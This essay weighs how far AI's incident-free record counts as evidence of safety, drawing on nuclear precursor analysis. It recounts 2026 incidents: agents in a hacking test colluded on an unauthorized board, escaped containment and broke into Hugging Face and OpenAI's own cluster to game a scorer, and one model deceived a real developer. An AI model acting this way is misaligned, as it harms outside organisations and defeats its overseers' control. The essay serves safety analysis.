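A hundred clean test results are strong evidence that a model is not just hiding its behaviour if it recognizes 90% of tests, but they are no evidence if it recognizes all of them. Researchers can partly measure how well models recognize tests, and they can make tests more realistic. But more capable models will probably be better at telling tests from real use, so the same test may become weaker evidence as the systems become more dangerous.

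Astra's score also did not establish how the next model would behave. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is a small example of good behaviour failing to carry over from one version to the next, though it also shows that testing can still reveal the problem.

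### Harm that grows by degrees

Optimists can reply that dangers rarely appear all at once. Faster cars cause worse crashes, but there is no speed at which a car goes from harmless to killing everybody on the road. If AI is like this, systems able to kill a thousand people will come before one able to kill a billion, and people will see the danger growing. A safe record at one level of capability would then be good evidence about the next level.

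METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from AI automating AI research or from AI copying itself and escaping human control. METR judged the new model a low-risk step from GPT-5 because the model's time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, was in line with the trend, and METR knew of no important change in its design, its training incentives or what it could access.

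This is a sound way to use past safety, because METR checked that the new system resembled the old one in the ways that mattered. But many small changes add up to a large one, so a company that tests its model at every step has much better evidence than one that tests GPT-5 and then assumes that everything built from it will be safe.

Even if the danger grows gradually, a clean record is also weak evidence of safety when progress is fast. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, the yearly chance of catastrophe doubles with it, and that chance is about to reach 20%. It was then 10% a year for the last four months, 5% a year for the four months before that, and so on. Over all the earlier periods, this adds up to only about a 6% or 7% chance that a catastrophe would already have happened. A clean record is therefore nearly as likely as it would be if AI were perfectly safe.

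The absence of smaller disasters would be much better evidence. If accidents that killed a hundred people were a hundred times as common as catastrophes throughout this period, we would expect six or seven by now, and the chance of having had none would be well under 1%. So optimists who believe that harm grows by degrees should rely mostly on the absence of smaller disasters rather than the absence of a catastrophe.

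The gradual picture fits accidents and misuse better than it fits an AI that deliberately hides its goals. Such an AI would have a reason to avoid causing even small harms until it could win, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it acted too early. But a weaker system might overestimate its chances, make an attempt and fail, which would warn people. So how reassuring gradual progress should be depends partly on whether AI becomes good at hiding its intentions before it becomes good at carrying them out.

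### A threshold that can always move

If AI passes some capability level without causing harm, anyone who believed the threshold for danger was there can say it must be higher. The Mechanize founders' complaint that stories of AI doom are unfalsifiable is fair against anyone who keeps raising the threshold without ever becoming less confident.

Someone who believes in the threshold can avoid the problem by saying in advance how likely she thinks each level of capability is to be the threshold. Suppose she divides her 30% equally among ten future levels, giving each a 3% chance. For simplicity, suppose also that crossing the threshold would cause unmistakable harm at once.

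| Levels passed safely | Chance that there is a threshold ahead | Chance that the next level is the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 15% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 4% | 4.1% |

This is like looking for a letter that may or may not be in a desk with ten drawers. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but slightly more likely that it is in the next drawer. The optimist is right that a believer in the threshold should become less confident as AI passes more levels safely, but the believer is also right that the next level is no safer than the last one seemed beforehand. If she still gives the threshold hypothesis 30% after six safe levels, without any new argument, she has moved the threshold to a higher level.

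Her belief should fall more slowly if harm takes time to appear. If the yearly hazard above the threshold is 20% and each level lasts four months, six safe levels should lower her belief only from 30% to about 27%. In that case, the fact that she has barely changed her mind does not show that she is being evasive.

People who predicted harm from earlier models should also lose some credibility. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would misuse it. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had warned about fake news and spam, not catastrophe, but this outcome is still a reason to give less weight to similar warnings about weak models.

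How much credibility a forecaster should lose for predicting a catastrophe that hasn't happened depends on how confident they were. If you trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave a 50% chance that AI would have caused a catastrophe by now while the other gave 2%, the absence of a catastrophe makes the second about twice as likely as the first to be the better guide. But someone who said that the AI of 2026 would be fairly harmless, and that the danger would come later, has not been wrong yet.

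Predictions about AI capability should be scored separately from predictions about danger. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, with Claude Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. Naam argues that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress on real research tasks. Both cases concern how fast AI is improving, so neither shows who is right about whether stronger AI will be dangerous.

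### Which explanations of future safety the record can test

Someone who expects humanity to survive AI should be able to say roughly how. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways it could happen and treats them as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

| Survival story | Why people survive | What AI's clean record adds |
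|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Almost nothing, though the speed of progress is relevant |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would produce it | Little, and it may make a ban less likely |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy us | Some evidence, but only from weaker systems |
| Oversight | People can detect and disable any AI that would destroy us | The most direct evidence, but only about overseeing today's systems |

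**Technical plateau.** Weak AI would have a clean safety record whether or not progress was about to stop. Fast progress is evidence against a plateau soon, and models' poor judgement is some evidence for one. METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next twelve months, according to Infobae, but METR was not confident about this. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, so even a plateau lasting decades would not settle their question.

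**Cultural plateau.** Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban on AI research, because they could persuade people that AI is dangerous and help rival countries agree on what to prohibit. In their hypothetical example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

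In this story, everything before 2040 looks like success, and that success helps cause the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates should be ready to use accidents and near-accidents to argue for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. They also admit that accidents often don't lead to bans. For example, no country has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

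**Alignment.** Today's systems provide some evidence about alignment, because developers can see whether their training methods produce the behaviour they want. For us to survive, it would be enough for AI to have no reason to destroy us, even if it did not care about us. But Cappelen and colleagues expect powerful AI to compete with people for resources and to resist human control, and a system too weak to win such a conflict has not yet had to choose whether to start one. If it behaves well only when observed, its record is evidence about oversight rather than alignment.

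**Oversight.** Catching and stopping a misbehaving system shows that the methods used worked on that system. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can keep working indefinitely. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and even a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. They also expect the lead to alternate between safety methods and dangerous abilities. If they are right, a clean record might only mean that safety methods are currently ahead.

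By their figures, if each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That chance falls to 1 in 10,000 if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. If today's record raises someone's confidence in oversight from 50% to 60% and leaves the other layers at 50%, their estimate of the overall risk should fall from 6.25% to 5%.

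Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that a plateau saves us, then alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk no higher than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but some optimists would readily accept 75%. The problems they raise for each survival story are reasons for doubt, but don't show how much doubt is warranted.

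### What would count against a threshold

The threshold hypothesis is testable if its supporters say what they expect. Several observations should make them less confident.

- **Safe years at a level they named in advance.** If someone says that AI able to run a company for a year without help would be dangerous, and many such systems then operate for years with real power and no serious harm, she should lower her estimate. The systems must have had the opportunity to cause harm, since a powerful model in a locked room is a much weaker test.
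- **Good behaviour that does not depend on being watched.** Researchers could compare how a model behaves in obvious tests, in realistic ones and in ordinary use. If stronger models behaved equally well in all three, even when researchers suppressed any suspicion of a test, hidden bad behaviour would become less likely.
- **Accurate predictions from weaker to stronger systems.** Developers could publish forecasts of how often their next model will deceive people or exceed its authority, and then test it. A long series of accurate forecasts, including some across large jumps in capability, would suggest that the danger does not change suddenly.
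- **An explanation of why a system is safe.** If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings, and show that their method also works on models deliberately trained to hide their goals, they would not have to rely on past behaviour alone.

If AI stopped improving, catastrophe would be less likely, but this wouldn't be evidence against the threshold hypothesis, because AI might have stopped below the threshold. Supporters of the always-safe hypothesis should also say what evidence would change their minds. One example could be a serious kind of misbehaviour that appears suddenly in a stronger model after careful tests of weaker models found no trace of it.

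## What AI incidents so far add to the record

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but in 2026 several broke into the computers of organizations unconnected to their tasks. A disaster usually takes several failures at once, and the individual failures are much more common than the disaster. So when a disaster has never happened, most of the evidence about its probability comes from how often those failures have occurred.

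Suppose an accident can happen only if three safeguards fail together, and a thousand trials have passed without one. By the surgeons' rule of three, the chance of an accident could still be as high as 0.3% per trial. But someone who kept notes might know that the first safeguard failed 50 times, that the second failed in 5 of those 50 cases, and that the third fails once in every hundred tests. Her estimate would be

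5% × 10% × 1% = 0.005%

or 1 in 20,000, which is sixty times lower than the limit she could set from survival alone. If the third safeguard failed one test in five, her estimate would be 1 in 1,000, and she would still have had about a one in three chance of seeing no accident.

### How reactor engineers learn from incidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made estimates like this since 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how its analysts work. In outline, the method has four steps:

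1. Power plants report every safety failure, as the law requires, and analysts set aside those that could not have led to core damage.
2. For each remaining incident, they draw a tree that branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail.
3. They treat the failures that really happened as certain and use ordinary failure rates for everything else. This gives the chance that the incident would have gone on to damage the core.
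4. They add up these chances and divide by the number of years that all the reactors have run.

If *c*ᵢ is the chance for incident *i*, the estimated rate of core damage is

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / reactor-years

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) calls an incident a precursor if the chance that it would lead to core damage was at least about one in a million, and a significant precursor if that chance was at least one in a thousand.

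The worst incident on its list happened in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to shut it down by hand and cool it with pumps that normally did other jobs. The analysts counted the fire and the loss of emergency cooling as certain, because they had happened, and estimated the chance that the other ways of cooling the core would fail too. They put the overall chance of core damage at 40%.

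The NRC's estimated probabilities of core damage for the significant precursors it lists from 1973 to 1978 add up to about 0.9, so these incidents alone would be expected to produce roughly one damaged core. Browns Ferry and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco, where faulty instruments misled the operators, account for 0.7 of that. None of these plants had yet suffered severe core damage, so somebody who looked only at accidents would have seen a perfect record until Three Mile Island in March 1979.

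The analysts did the calculations after the accident, so this was not a successful prediction. Their early models were also crude. For 1969 to 1979 they examined about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated about one severely damaged core per 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimated rate was fourteen times lower. Sattison attributes much of that drop to safer plants, but he warns that the models and selection rules changed too often to infer long-term trends from the programme's reports.

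The NRC's term "precursor" covers everything from a faulty pump to Browns Ferry. For AI, it is useful to separate near-misses from precursors in a narrower sense. A near-miss would have become a catastrophe if one or a few more things had gone wrong. A precursor is one step on a path to catastrophe that happens without the other steps. Browns Ferry was a near-miss of core damage, while a backup generator that fails a routine test when the main power is on is a precursor.

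### Why there was little to analyse before 2026

Until 2025, AI had produced little evidence of either kind. AI systems had been involved in ordinary accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, and researchers had provoked alarming behaviour in staged experiments. But there were few public reports of a system taking a step toward catastrophe in a situation nobody had set up.

That could have meant AI was safe, but there are two other explanations, and each predicts something different about what people would find later.

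| Why there were few incidents | What people should find later |
|---|---|
| The systems were safe | Few incidents, even with stronger systems and closer monitoring |
| Nobody was looking | Unnoticed incidents in old logs |
| The systems were too weak | Incidents involving newer, more capable systems |

Direct evidence supports the third explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about ten years ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept collecting the same targets to get more points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The program could do no harm because it could only steer a boat, but OpenAI identifies the same behavior as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face.

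The second explanation, poor detection, is also partly right. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The timeline also dates several other incidents that came to light months late, all from May 2026 or later. This suggests that the weakness of earlier models explains more of the lack of reported incidents before then than poor detection does, unless companies have searched their recent logs more thoroughly.

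### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the models off the open internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

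The dates come from OpenAI's account and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide that the test can continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal system. OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the weaknesses it has found. |
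| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents are back on the internet within about a day. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests and to connect them with the attack. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes METR and Redwood Research's findings that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that a lawsuit by the state of California cites about 17,600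 hostile actions over two and a half days, followed by two weeks of repairs.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program. They already had a way to get the answers, but they wrongly believed the program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack therefore didn't improve their scores.

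### Other incidents in 2026

The Associated Press timeline describes similar incidents at other companies. The delays before the public heard about them are nearly as informative as the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, in a security test | May | 18 September | Hacked three companies |
| Agents that may have been OpenAI's, on a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Crude attacks that apparently failed |
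| An OpenAI agent, on an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Got in but accessed no personal information |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | Sent a false tip about a murder, which never reached the police |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, in a British government test | Summer | 23 October | Tried to get malware into a real software project |

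In the last of these, the UK AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software developer, who would have had to approve the malware. Anthropic said the model was very hard to redirect, even after being told it was dealing with real people.

Smaller cases occurred earlier in the year. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) reports that in March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency.

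### How close these incidents came to catastrophe

None of these incidents was a near miss for an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would have required several more steps, including some that no AI system is known to have taken. The table lists steps that a permanent loss of human control might involve.

| Step | Known cases by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI acts against its developers' wishes | Many |
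| It gets out of the environment meant to contain it | Several companies |
| Large numbers of agents work together without permission | OpenAI |
| It deceives a person to get what it needs | Mythos 5 tried |
| It takes over its developers' computers | One OpenAI research cluster, for a short time |
| It pursues a goal that requires lasting power | None |
| It keeps running after people try to shut it down | None |
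| It gains the means to kill or overpower people on a huge scale | None |

The attack on Hugging Face was a precursor to catastrophe and also a serious accident for Hugging Face. The Mythos 5 incident was a precursor too, because it involved deceiving a person, which the July agents rarely seemed motivated to do. The false murder tip was an ordinary accident, in which a model assigned to try things out on randomly chosen web pages filled in the wrong form.

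These steps occurred in different systems, which is somewhat reassuring. At Browns Ferry, the failures happened together in one reactor, which is why the chance of disaster was so high. The closest AI parallel was at OpenAI, where the same group of agents escaped, cooperated and took over some of the company's computers.

People disagree about how close the agents were to wanting power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It seemed to be finding out what it could do, and was fairly cautious. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organization Palisade Research, thinks the model escaped before it had any plan for using the internet. If so, the agents were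 already gathering a minor kind of power, though they wanted it in order to pass a test.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI agents may soon have the missing abilities. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his September prediction that within six to twelve months a group of agents like this could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is about stronger systems, so it doesn't make the July attack a near-miss.

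### A broken record, or a record of small failures

AI still hasn't caused a catastrophe, but the incidents contradict any claim that AI systems only do what people ask or stay where people put them. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the gorilla problem, calls the incidents "significant loss of control events" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The sceptics who wrote in Noema expected AI on a path to extinction to raise red flags first. Anyone who treated the lack of red flags as evidence of safety should count those that have now appeared as evidence of danger, because otherwise the argument could only ever support the case for safety.

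The failures were small, and the known harm consists of stolen data, repair work and embarrassment. Optimists can add that people noticed the failures and companies corrected them. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its products have. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have recognized the attack as unsafe, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check how well safeguards work.

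The claim that people noticed is only partly true. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping. The Australian government learned of the June intrusion about three months later, and the prime minister complained about the delay. Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

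Correction has been slower still. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for about a day. In September another agent got out and contacted an outside chatbot. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that OpenAI discovered this only afterwards and has since barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave as Mythos 5 did. Companies seem to be learning from their mistakes, but it has taken them several attempts.

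The incidents also support the optimists, because they are evidence that dangerous behaviour shows up first in failures that people survive and can study. Investigators could even read the agents' written reasoning. If that stays true, a few years of close monitoring without a worse incident would be much better evidence of safety than the quiet years before 2026.

That depends on future agents being as open with people as the July agents, which tried to fool a scoring program but hardly ever tried to fool people. Agents that tried to fool people would leave fewer traces, so the incidents we know about may come mostly from systems that weren't hiding what they did.

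### What incident records leave out

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, so they miss most of what happens inside companies. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were then examining tens of thousands of episodes. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times. These totals differ mostly because nobody has agreed on what to count.

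Most of the tens of thousands of episodes are probably trivial. In the first reactor study, fewer than one report in a hundred was a precursor. If there were 20,000 independent episodes and none led to catastrophe, the rule of three puts the average chance of catastrophe per episode at no more than about 1 in 6,700. But a few episodes could have been far more dangerous than the average, as Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were among reactor incidents.

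The records also rarely include how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Anthropic's review is an exception, with three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Even this rate may be misleading, because if most of those runs offered no way to reach a real organization, the models broke in much more often when they had the opportunity.

People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. After computer failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the agency that runs American air traffic control, the US homeland security secretary suggested that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and a router installation.

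Independent investigators have seen only a small part of the evidence. According to METR, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

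Nuclear regulators have a great advantage here. American reactor operators must report failures by law, an NRC inspector works at every plant, and the penalties are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". He also warns that concern for trade secrets and fear of repercussions discourage honest reporting. AI companies have reason to worry about both. Centrum.cz reports that California's figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's internal investigation, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces. Where reporting is voluntary, a company that counts its failures carefully may look worse than one that doesn't count them. A law requiring every company to report its failures would reduce that problem.

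### What an estimate would need

Counting incidents is not enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose California is right about the 80 cases. Someone who thinks each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe would put the total risk at about 8%. Someone who thinks the chance was 1 in 10 million would put it at 1 in 125,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they agree about every incident.

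To narrow that gap, researchers would need several things that reactor analysts already have:

- **The number of opportunities.** Companies would have to say how many times agents ran, what they could reach and which safeguards were on.
- **One definition.** Every company would have to report the same kinds of incident, including those that its safeguards stopped.
- **How far each incident went.** A report should say which safeguards failed, which one finally worked, and how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed.
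- **Failure rates for the remaining safeguards.** Reactor analysts know how often a backup pump fails because plants test their pumps regularly. Companies could test their monitoring and shutdown systems in the same way.
- **An agreed tree of steps to catastrophe.** Engineers know how a reactor core melts. Researchers still dispute which steps an AI catastrophe would require.

They would also need separate figures for each generation of models.

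Even then, the reactor method would fit AI imperfectly. Multiplying failure rates works best when safeguards fail independently, or when analysts know how the failures are linked. Unlike reactor pumps, the agents in July searched for weaknesses, and when one found a way out, it told the others. An estimate that treated each agent's escape as independent would greatly understate the risk from hundreds of cooperating agents.
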